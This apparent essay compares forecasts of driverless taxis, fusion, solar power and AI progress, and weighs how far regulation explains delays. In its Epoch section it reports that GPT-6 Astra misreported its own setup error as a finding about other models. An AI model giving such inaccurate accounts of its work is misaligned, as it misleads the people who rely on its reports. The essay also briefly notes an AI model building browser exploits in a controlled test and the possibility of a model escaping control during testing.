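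Whether Brooks's forecast survives depends on how the growth continues. Waymo added nine cities in eight months. At nine more every eight months, it would reach 50 in the spring of 2029, and Brooks would be right. If the number instead keeps multiplying by 2.8 every eight months, it would reach 50 in mid-2027, and he would be wrong. Two counts of cities can't show which is the better model. But the faster path requires 36 launches in ten months, each with its own depots and perhaps permits, so Brooks's date looks safer. (Other companies' cities count too. Tesla's service in Fort Worth, for instance, adds one that isn't on Waymo's list.)

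### Whether AI will spread slowly

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to follow a path like that of electricity. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal, so a normal technology can still transform the economy. Narayanan's slides on the essay separate three stages. Invention produces a method, such as a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Innovation turns the method into a product, such as a code editor with the model built in. During diffusion, people try the product and then organisations adapt to it. Each stage has its own speed limit, so the effects unfold over decades. A better model directly speeds up only the first stage. A hospital that buys a product based on the model still has to retrain its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

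Company accounts offer some support. *Margins stay flat outside big tech as workers gain leverage* (Linford, 2026) reports an analysis of 493 companies by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo. Outside the seven largest technology firms, both profit margins and inflation-adjusted revenue per worker were flat. Factory owners who had only swapped a steam engine for an electric motor would have seen similar results. But there could still be real gains that these measures miss. If competing firms all use AI to do the same work more cheaply, they may have to pass the savings on to customers, and neither measure would rise.

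The opposing case starts from how quickly people took up AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology* points out that Narayanan and Kapoor themselves cite the figures. About 40% of American adults used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, whereas personal computers took three years to reach 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this comparison ignores how much people use AI and how little it costs to try. An employee who consults a chatbot for 15 minutes a week counts as a user, though that is only 0.6% of a 40-hour week.

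They are right about intensity, but the low cost is also a reason to expect faster diffusion. Factory owners had to abandon buildings, while a chatbot runs on a computer or phone that its user already has. Programmers took up coding assistants early, and even Brooks, who is sceptical of most claims about AI, wrote that these tools had evolved rapidly and made real progress within a narrow field. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that biologists' papers now acknowledge using language models almost as often as specialised AI tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Biologists use language models to review literature, write and code, and a researcher can change how they do these tasks without their department having to reorganise. This suggests that AI spreads much faster where one person can adopt it alone than where an organisation has to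 change first.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* also objects that a gradual transformation can still differ in kind from earlier ones. This objection is about direction, so it could be correct even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about timing.

Their forecast is hard to score because "over decades" isn't a specific date. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) warns that people who adopted its view because OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them may have misunderstood it. By the same reasoning, one excellent model wouldn't refute it. However, Narayanan has given at least one condition with a date. According to the online discussion *Is "AI as normal technology" a misnomer?*, a fairly general-purpose personal assistant that worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026 would significantly change Narayanan's assessment.

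By November 2026 AI had come close enough for people to disagree about whether it had met that condition. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.2, a model from the AI company Anthropic, for the most impressive thing it could make. On the first attempt it produced a complete video that Mollick thought was at the level of a human expert. Mollick calls the model "almost" AGI, defined here as matching most experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. The model still falls well behind people in parts of many tasks, and most jobs include much more than computer work. A single video also can't show whether a model would get ordinary work right week after week, as a personal assistant must.

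### Epoch's test of real work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on its staff's regular tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. It graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two best models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of this work if an employee had submitted it.

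The models may have met mostly the easier requirements, so 65% doesn't mean they were 65% of the way to doing the job. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra had to test other models but set too tight a limit on how much text they could produce, so 22% of the runs gave no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A manager who trusted that report would have misjudged the models because of a mistake in the set-up.

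Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six models, including newer versions of both leaders. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The two score roughly the same on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks, so a company choosing by that index would have missed the 17-percentage-point gap. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, offers an explanation for such gaps: the easier a task is to measure with a benchmark, the less it tends to resemble professional work.

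A model can also score well on average and still produce very little work that needs no correction, just as a speech recognizer with a low word error rate can still get most long commands wrong. A model that meets each of ten independent requirements 82% of the time will meet all ten in about one attempt in seven. At 95%, it will do so in about six attempts in ten. As scores rise steadily, the number of tasks a company can hand over may therefore stay low at first and then increase quickly.

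This has already happened with one of Epoch's tasks. Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart in one try, so Epoch partly automated that step and dropped it from the test. Removing tasks that models can do keeps the average score down, so someone who followed only that score would underestimate progress. Epoch is also a single research organisation, and its work may demand more judgment than many office jobs.

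Companies can use a model long before it meets every requirement, as long as correcting its draft takes less time than doing the work from scratch. But the model also has to be worth its price. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, write that many tasks already can't justify the cost of Fable 5.2. They expect AI's effects to become even more uneven across the economy, since the most valuable work can justify the cost of the most expensive models.

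### Effects that need only one user

A new technology can raise productivity across an economy or greatly change employment only after many employers have adopted it. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, most of these effects will take decades for AI, even if models keep improving quickly.

A cyberattack needs only one capable user. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, Epoch used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model worked backwards from fixes that programmers had written but users had not yet received. This was possible because fixes spread slowly. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws, but a fix protects people only once they have installed it.

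AI research can also speed up without wide adoption. A laboratory can use its own models to design the next ones without having any customers for them, and it can reorganise one team without waiting for a whole industry to change. A dangerous model could do harm before it goes on sale if it got out of control during testing.

Anyone forecasting AI's effect on employment must therefore estimate how fast employers will adopt it, and the logistic curve shows how uncertain that estimate will be. For AI-assisted hacking, it is enough to predict when one affordable model will be good enough, and one already is for attacks like those on Firefox.

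## How much delay regulation explains

A company with a working, affordable product may still need government permission to use it, and companies that miss a promised date often blame the regulator. Comparing places with different rules is a rough check on that explanation. For driverless taxis, the law probably explains most of the recent delay in New York, at most about 16 months of delay in San Francisco, and very little in Arizona.

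### How rules change a date

The simplest kind of rule forbids a product until a regulator approves it. Service can't start until the product is ready and the permission has come, so the rule causes a delay of

permission date − readiness date

if that number is positive, and no delay otherwise. Suppose the makers of the orchard robot finish it in 2030. A permit costs them nothing if it arrives in 2028, but three years if it arrives in 2033.

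Outsiders rarely know when a company was ready to launch, but they can usually look up when it got permission and when service began. A long gap between those two dates suggests that the technology or the business caused the delay, because the company was already free to start. A short gap is harder to interpret, because the company may have been waiting for the regulator or may have applied only once it was nearly ready. Permission and readiness also affect each other, since few companies will spend money preparing to launch in a place that bans their product.

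Rules can delay a technology without forbidding it. If nobody knows whether the farmer or the manufacturer would pay when a robot injures a worker, insurers can't price the risk and cautious farmers wait.

Standards written for older designs are another obstacle. American vehicle standards assumed that every vehicle had a human driver, a steering wheel and pedals. General Motors (GM) planned a taxi called the Origin that had none of these, and asked for an exemption in February 2022. The government had still not decided when GM shelved the vehicle in July 2024, citing regulatory uncertainty as well as cost.

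Regulation can also help a technology arrive sooner. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *NRC Proposes Regulatory Framework for Fusion* (2026), describes proposed American fusion rules as a way to reduce ambiguity for investors and developers. A lender may prefer a strict rule to an unknown one because it can at least estimate what the strict rule will cost.

### Driverless taxis in Arizona, California, New York and Wuhan

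The table gives the dates for paid or public rides with nobody in the driver's seat.

| Place | Rule | Permission | Service began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix area, Arizona | Governor's order; no special taxi permit for driverless cars | March 2018 | October 2020 (Waymo) |
| San Francisco, California | Permits from two state agencies | June 2022 (Cruise), August 2023 (Waymo) | the same months |
| Wuhan, China | City permit | August 2022 (Baidu) | the same month |
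| New York City | A driver must be at the wheel | none | not yet |

Arizona is the clearest case. In March 2018 its governor explicitly allowed cars with no one on board, which Waymo was already testing there. Waymo took another 31 months to open driverless rides to the public, in part of the Phoenix suburbs. Lighter rules elsewhere could not have made the earliest of the car executives' predictions come true, because the technology wasn't ready even where the law allowed it.

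In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a driverless car may use the roads, and the Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether it may carry paying passengers. Waymo's paid service in San Francisco began almost three years after its service near Phoenix, and Waymo spent much of that time learning to drive on harder streets, so regulation explains only part of the gap. The permits delayed Waymo by about 16 months if it was ready for the public in March 2022, when it began carrying its own employees around San Francisco without a driver, and by less if it needed more time.

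The Chinese internet company Baidu got permission to charge for driverless rides in Wuhan only two months after Cruise, GM's driverless-taxi company, got it in San Francisco. Baidu started with five cars, in daytime and in one district. The comparison is loose because the companies and cars were different. Still, a Chinese city keen to attract the industry and a California process involving two agencies led to permission at nearly the same time, which suggests that the state of the technology strongly influenced the timing.

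California's newest approval shows that permission can come before service. On 14 August 2026 the CPUC allowed Waymo to expand across the Bay Area, to Sacramento and through Southern California to the Mexican border. Maxwell (2026) notes in *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* that the DMV had approved the same areas in 2025, so the second permit came at least seven months after the first. Waymo began opening in San Diego within weeks. Waiting for the second permit may have delayed that opening, but Waymo opened in Denver and Tampa, where the CPUC has no authority, at about the same time, so San Diego may simply have been next on its list.

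Most of the newly permitted area won't have service until Waymo itself expands into it. Hubbard found that the company's filing now lists 6,298 census tracts, up from 1,796, and says the increase reflects Waymo's intentions more than its growth.

In February 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul withdrew a proposal that would have allowed driverless taxis in the state outside New York City (IT之家, *纽约叫停自动驾驶出租车扩张计划，Waymo 表示失望*, 2026). By June, Waymo was operating in ten other American cities, and Popa (2026), in *New York City has defeated Waymo*, attributed its absence from New York to opposition from the mayor, the taxi lobby and unions. The law is the obvious explanation for that absence, because Waymo's cars and software were largely the same as in the cities where it operated. But nobody can say exactly when Waymo would have opened in New York without the legal barrier, because the company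 would first have had to learn the city's traffic and winters.

The companies act as if the law matters. Jefferson (2026), in *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year*, reports their spending on lobbying New York officials in the first half of 2026. The $15 million figure overstates the effort on driverless cars, though, because an Uber-backed group campaigning on insurance reported $12.7 million in the same period.

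Federal standards cover how a vehicle is built, while states largely decide whether it may operate without a driver. In early September 2026, Tesla launched the version of its Cybercab that has no steering wheel in six cities in Texas and Florida. Khalifeh (2026) reported in *Autonomous Tesla Cybercabs hit the streets of New York City* that the Cybercabs there that month had a steering wheel and a person behind it. Federal standards were therefore no longer keeping all cars without steering wheels off the road, and federal law had not overridden New York's requirement for a driver.

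### The suspension and end of Cruise

Brooks credits Cruise with the first regular driverless service in a major American city's downtown. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed in the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, hit the pedestrian and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and steered the car towards the kerb, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet.

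Cruise met the DMV the next day. The DMV said the video Cruise showed ended when the car first stopped, and that officials learned about the dragging later from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. A law firm that Cruise and GM hired to investigate found that employees had meant to play the whole video to regulators but had connection problems, and that they never mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise also left the dragging out of a written report to the federal road-safety agency. In November 2024 the company admitted to federal prosecutors that the report was false and agreed to pay $500,000.

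California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, mainly because it judged that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. The order still let Cruise test with drivers and did not apply outside California, but two days later Cruise chose to stop its driverless cars in every other state too. It then recalled 950 cars to correct the software.

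GM withdrew its funding for Cruise's taxi business in December 2024, more than 13 months after the California suspension. It cited the time and money needed to expand, and growing competition. The suspension was still in force, but it had no fixed length and Cruise could have applied to end it. By then Cruise was again testing in several cities with people at the wheel.

So the regulator stopped one service in one state. Cruise itself stopped the rest, and GM made the stop permanent. The suspension surely made GM's choice easier, since each idle month cost money and lengthened Waymo's lead. It is unclear whether Cruise could have kept its permits by describing the dragging at once, because the DMV also objected to the cars themselves. But a regulator has good reason to make a company wait longer if it can't trust the company's reports.

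Waymo operated in the same city under the same rules as Cruise, but it kept its permits and won approval for Los Angeles in March 2024. A forecast of driverless taxis in San Francisco for 2024 was therefore right despite Cruise's suspension, unless it specified that Cruise would run them.

### Fusion rules before fusion plants

American regulators settled on a general approach to fusion before anyone had built a fusion power station. In 2009 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asserted its authority over commercial fusion, but told its staff not to spend much on rules until deployment became more predictable. In 2019 Congress ordered the NRC to write rules for advanced reactors, including fusion, by the end of 2027.

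In January 2023 the NRC's staff offered three options for regulating fusion machines. The agency could treat them like fission reactors, apply its rules for byproduct material, or start with the byproduct rules and move some designs to the fission approach. The byproduct rules already cover radioactive material in devices from portable gauges to large industrial irradiators. The commissioners chose those rules for fusion in April 2023.

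The NRC's *Regulatory Framework for Fusion Machines* (2026) gives the physical reasons for regulating fusion more lightly than fission. A fission reactor runs on a chain reaction that operators must control, and its fuel produces so much heat after shutdown that it needs emergency cooling. A fusion reaction stops by itself when the plasma escapes or cools, and the NRC doesn't expect the remaining heat to require an emergency system. Fusion machines would still hold tritium and produce radioactive metal. An operator would need an emergency plan for the surrounding area if an accident could expose someone off the site to more than 1 rem of radiation. The lighter treatment applies to the designs companies are now developing, and NRC staff must go back to the commissioners if a future design proves much more hazardous.

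Even this limited rule has been slow. The NRC's *Fusion Machine Rulemaking Status* (2026) shows that staff sent the draft for approval in December 2024, but the NRC didn't publish it until February 2026. The NRC expects to finish by December 2027, more than four and a half years after the commissioners' choice. It estimates the rule's net benefit at only about $1.4 million, not counting the value of faster licensing.

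Companies have still been able to get licences during the wait, because the NRC lets many states license byproduct material themselves. Tennessee's fusion rules took effect on 9 June 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Tennessee becomes first US state to set up fusion regulations* (2026). The state announced a licence for Type One Energy, a fusion company, on 31 August, less than eight months after the company applied in January. Nuclear Newswire's *Tennessee issues commercial fusion license to Type One Energy for Bull Run* (2026) reports that the company can now break ground on the first phase, a prototype, and expects its power plant to be running by 2034, about eight years after the licence. If the plant is late, this licence will explain little of the delay, although later phases may need further approvals.

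### The dispute over fission

Fission is harder to judge because regulators stay involved throughout construction. The best historical evidence that they cause delay comes from the period after the Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania in March 1979. The NRC issued no new operating licences for most of a year and ordered changes to plants already under construction. Builders had to redo finished work while paying interest on their loans.

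Critics also object to the ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable") standard, which requires operators to make every reasonable effort to keep radiation exposure as far below the legal limit as is practical. So an operator who has met the limit still can't be sure of having done enough. The NRC now proposes to replace ALARA with what it considers clearer and more objective requirements.

On the other side, American utilities were already cancelling reactors in the mid-1970s, as growth in electricity demand slowed. More recent plants in three countries also ran very late after getting permission to build:

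| Reactor | Permission to build | Planned start | First supplied power | Years late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olkiluoto 3, Finland | 2005 | 2009 | 2022 | 13 |
| Flamanville 3, France | 2007 | 2012 | 2024 | 12 |
| Vogtle 3, United States | 2012 | 2016 | 2023 | 7 |

Three different regulators oversaw these projects, so peculiarities of American law cannot explain all the delays. The builders were using new designs in countries that had started few reactors for many years, and they had trouble with unfinished drawings, faulty work and suppliers. But all three regulators were strict, and some of the rework was needed to satisfy them. We can therefore infer less from the gap after permission for fission than for taxis in Arizona. The gap suggests that faster initial licensing would not have kept these projects on schedule, but it does not show how much looser standards during construction would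 have helped.

The United States is now trying both. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to overhaul its rules by the end of 2026. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes one proposal of 553 pages, and there are several dozen others. The NRC has also issued three construction permits for advanced reactors this year (NRC, 2026). Yet *A 'wholesale revision' of US nuclear rules is on the table* (Martucci, 2026) reports that experts expect few if any new reactors to start before 2030. If plants built under the new rules take as long as Vogtle did, the case against regulation will be much weaker, but nobody will know until well into the 2030s.

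### Why forecasters misjudge rules in both directions

Engineers asked for a date tend to say when their product will be ready. That date would have been a reasonable forecast of first service in Arizona, but it would already be years too early for New York.

Forecasters who consider the law often assume it will stay the same. Someone who assumed in 2020 that fusion plants would need the same licences as fission plants would have allowed too much time for approval. Announced changes are not reliable either. Anyone who added upstate New York to a forecast because of Hochul's proposal had to remove it when she dropped the proposal.

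Accidents are the hardest to allow for, because in any single year the likeliest outcome is that nothing happens. Suppose a company has a 10% chance each year of an accident that leads to a two-year suspension. Over ten years, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65

A forecaster who assumes the most likely outcome for each year leaves out a delay that will probably occur at some point. Such delays happen even in places with permissive rules. In March 2018, less than three weeks after Arizona's governor signed an order allowing driverless cars, an Uber test car with a safety driver on board killed a pedestrian in Tempe. The governor suspended Uber's tests eight days later, though Waymo continued testing.

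Safer cars don't necessarily reduce this risk, because the public notices the number of accidents more easily than the rate per mile. At their current mileage and crash rate, Waymo's cars would be in a crash that kills or seriously injures someone about once every 23 weeks, regardless of who was at fault. If the fleet drove ten times as far at the same crash rate, that would happen about every 16 days, and any of these crashes could prompt a governor or regulator to act.

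## Forecasts that were too late: solar power and recent AI

For years, forecasters of solar power predicted dates that were too late, and most forecasters of AI have done the same since 2025. Companies building self-driving cars and fusion reactors, by contrast, promised dates that were too early.

### Solar panels

In 2009 the world had about 23 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity. That year the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, projected 244 GW by 2030. The world passed that level in 2016, so the signed timing error was −14 years on a 21-year horizon, more than twice what the 30 per cent rule allows.

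The IEA's figures imply growth of about 12% a year, but capacity grew by more than 40% a year. The projection implied an average of 10.5 GW of new panels a year, and the world installed more than that in 2010. In most of its outlooks over the following decade, the IEA raised its starting point to match the latest installations but still projected roughly flat yearly installations, so it kept underestimating growth.

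The IEA calls these projections scenarios, meaning they show what would happen if governments kept to their stated policies. Like the 1976 fusion plan, they were conditional forecasts, and governments later adopted new subsidies. That is a reasonable defence of any single outlook, but after several had missed in the same direction, planners had good reason to expect more subsidies and more panels than the next one showed.

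Forecasters also underestimated how fast costs would fall. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compares experts' old forecasts for six energy technologies with what four simple models would have predicted from the same past years, and checks both against actual costs in 2019. Some of the models assumed that costs fall by a steady percentage each year, and others were experience curves. The models' median forecasts were closer to the actual costs than the experts' were, and their ranges contained those costs more often. Yet every method underestimated progress in almost every technology.

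This doesn't show that trend models are too cautious in general. In Farmer and Lafond's tests on 53 technologies, progress beyond 11 years tended to be slightly slower than the trend implied.

Expert forecasts can also prove far off within a few years. In 2020, wind power specialists forecast costs for 2050 that were half what a similar survey had predicted five years earlier, according to *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021). *Clean technology cost projections* reports that even after such corrections, many projections remain too pessimistic, especially for solar panels and batteries.

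### How recent AI forecasts scored

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has the most useful collection of recent AI forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the institute's monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, other specialists and the general public. The panel also includes superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting events, mostly geopolitical ones.

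*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of progress with forecasts by these groups, AI company leaders and Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025. The table adds the panel's median forecasts for one question from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
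|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3, by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
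| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% at the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the first two tests were too low even though they were higher than most of the panel's. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Only the company leaders were generally too optimistic, and only slightly.

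The panel answered the question about task length between 20 April and 11 May 2026, when the record was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes. This already met the public's forecast for December and nearly met the experts'.

The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, which would make the signed timing error −28 years, compared with +29 for Simon and Newell's chess forecast. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a solution by the end of 2027.

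Forecasts about the wider economy were much more accurate. Most forecasters, including Todd, had expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and there hasn't been one.

The result depends on which forecasts are chosen. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) follows 11 of the loudest public predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had settled five, four of which had named a date that was too early. Three of those four were about work, predicting that radiologists would be obsolete, that AI would write 90% of code, and that AI agents would join the workforce. The fifth, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, was correct. Five forecasts picked for being loud can't show how accurate forecasters are in general, but they fit Todd's evidence, in which AI did better than expected on tests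 while the economy changed little.

A single forecast can be wrong in both directions. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described month by month how AI might automate its own development during 2027, their single most likely year, though their median dates were somewhat later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) checked the scenario's measurable predictions in February and found progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July, Lifland and Kokotajlo had raised the estimate to about 75%. At 65%, a development that the scenario placed 12 months ahead would take about 18 months.

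The results behind that average varied widely. Second Thoughts, a blog, pointed out that AI was speeding up AI research by only 17% of the amount predicted for that date. But revenue was higher than predicted. The scenario had the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion.

### Researchers' dates and the Remote Labor Index

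Surveys of AI researchers show how suddenly expectations can change. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. They gave a 50% chance that machines could outperform people at every possible task by 2047. That date had been 2061 in a 2016 survey and 2060 in a 2022 survey, so most of the change came in about a year. Speech researchers' forecast dates had become later between 1997 and 2009, although their systems were improving.

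The change between survey rounds is more informative than the date itself. When the researchers were asked when every occupation could be fully automated, which sounds like nearly the same event, their 50% date was 2116. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the organisers also have to make several judgments when they fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves. These problems affect the change between rounds less, because the questions stayed very similar. But the 2023 survey drew on authors from six leading publication venues instead of two, which may account for part of the shift.

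Progress has also been fast on realistic work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and counted how often the result was at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

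That is about four doublings in 13 months, or one about every three months. Anthropic reports scores of about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, half of Fable's score, so at this pace they were roughly three months behind. The doublings can't continue, because two more would take Fable's score past 100%. Fable also met Epoch's standard for employees on none of its tasks, so a high score on freelance projects doesn't mean a company could hand over a whole job to the model.

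### Why progress beat the forecasts

People tend to extend a curve as if it were a straight line. Suppose a model's score on a test rises from 2% to 4% in three months. Someone who expects two more points every three months forecasts 12% after another year, but if the score keeps doubling every three months, it will reach 64%. Todd made this mistake, not fully appreciating that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

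Todd also had to guess which trend would last. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimated that AI was progressing about 50% faster in 2025 than it had historically, by METR's measure of task length. Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new, faster one, and the faster one continued. His choice was reasonable at the time and would have looked wise if progress had slowed.

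A second cause is that early success brings in money for further development. When people bought solar panels, manufacturers could build more factories and cut prices, which brought in more buyers. AI companies now have a similar cycle. CFG's *Beyond the AI hype* describes technology firms investing hundreds of billions of dollars, partly because customers wanted more AI than the firms could supply. Fusion laboratories had nothing to sell, so a successful experiment did not fund the next one.

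AI has also advanced on many tasks at once because the same general methods improve mathematics, programming and writing. A forecaster who underestimates those methods will be too pessimistic about all three. The results in Todd's comparison are therefore less independent than they look, since the surprises on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the length of software tasks probably have the same cause.

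Small or easily copied products spread quickly. A household can buy a few solar panels without waiting for anyone to finance a power station. *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* attributes the faster spread of small-scale technologies to their lower risks and investment barriers. Software needs computing power, but it doesn't need a new factory for each user. CFG quotes an OpenAI employee's figure that the price of AI models fell by 99% in 18 months, a decline that took solar power almost 40 years.

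These causes apply unevenly to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Investment can keep speeding up progress, though Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in training compute and research staff to slow. General methods have helped most where a computer can check the answer, as in programming, but much valuable work can't be checked that way. Copying a model costs little, so a hospital can easily give its staff access to one, but reorganising the hospital takes more than access. On the other hand, AI can help to design better AI, which solar panels can't do for solar power.

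### Current dates for AGI

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. One test Hassabis proposes is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can work out general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. In October 2026 Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, according to Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon'*. The Chinese news site The Paper quotes Hassabis's June estimate of three to five years. In four months, then, the later end of the range moved from mid-2031 to late 2029. (Kanchwala notes that news outlets disagree about some of the earlier figures.)

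Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, uses a lower threshold. His "minimal AGI" can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. He expects full AGI, which could also match exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years later. In 2023 he had already told Patel there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. In November 2026 he gave a provisional estimate of 65% for minimal AGI before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Legg has kept nearly the same date as it approached, unlike forecasters who always put AI 20 years away.

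The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive. Roughly, this means a company would rather lose all its human researchers, even if they were the best in the world, than its AI ones. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think this will probably happen in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

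Their main reason is METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone had sped up progress to 1.7 times its past rate, five months earlier than *AI 2027* had forecast. Less than three months before, the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance by November. If METR's estimate is too high, they lose most of their case for the new date.

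The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives much later dates for a more demanding event. To count as AGI in its forecasts, a system must outperform a strong professional, one better than 90% of colleagues, in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of the occupation's useful non-physical tasks and cost no more than five times as much as a person. In spring 2026 the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century would move the experts' median date to roughly the late 2050s.

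Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI forecasts, doubts the early dates. Elon Musk predicted in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any one person by around the end of 2025, and in August 2026 that it would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) treats the second prediction as the first with a later date, and points out that AI still makes things up. He offered Musk a million-dollar bet both times and got no answer. Marcus was right about 2025 but has also been too pessimistic. When Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted AI's coming success in mathematics in July 2025, Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

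| Forecaster | Event | Current date | Earlier date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | All human cognitive abilities | late 2028 to late 2029 | mid-2029 to mid-2031 (June 2026) |
| Legg | Tasks that most people typically do | 65% before 2028 | 50% by 2028 |
| AI Futures Project | Replaces the best human AI researchers | probably 2027 | even odds before 2029 (Kokotajlo, August 2026) |
| Panel experts | Beats strong professionals in every non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 | not available |
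| Published AI researchers, 2023 | Beats people at every possible task | 2047 | 2060 (2022) |
| Marcus | Superhuman at everything digital | doubts 2027 | doubted Musk's 2025 date |

Some of these forecasts can come true together. A system that does most people's ordinary tasks in 2027 would fulfill Legg's forecast, but it could still fall short of the best lawyers and engineers until 2050.

### Whether to move today's dates earlier or later

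The fact that recent AI forecasts were too late doesn't show that AGI will also arrive sooner than people now expect. Forecasts for self-driving cars were too early, and extrapolating from those would suggest that AGI will arrive later than expected.

Superforecasters and researchers were too pessimistic about recent AI progress, but AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what the leaders expected in six months took six to 18 months. Applying the same factors to Hassabis's forecast of two to three years gives two to nine years, or late 2028 to 2035. The rule is based on forecasts over months and may not hold over years, but it does show that the recent record is no reason to move every date earlier. Correcting for that record would move the panel's 2050 date earlier and Hassabis's date later.

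It also matters whether the event is more like a benchmark or a driverless taxi. A benchmark score rises with each additional problem AI solves, and a wrong answer harms nobody. The panel's AGI has to succeed in every non-physical occupation, so it can't arrive until AI succeeds in the hardest one, and in some occupations a rare mistake could have serious consequences. A superhuman AI researcher has to master only one occupation, and a laboratory can discard a failed experiment. Forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher therefore seem more likely to be too late, for the same reasons as the benchmark forecasts, while the panel's AGI faces more of the problems that delayed self-driving cars.

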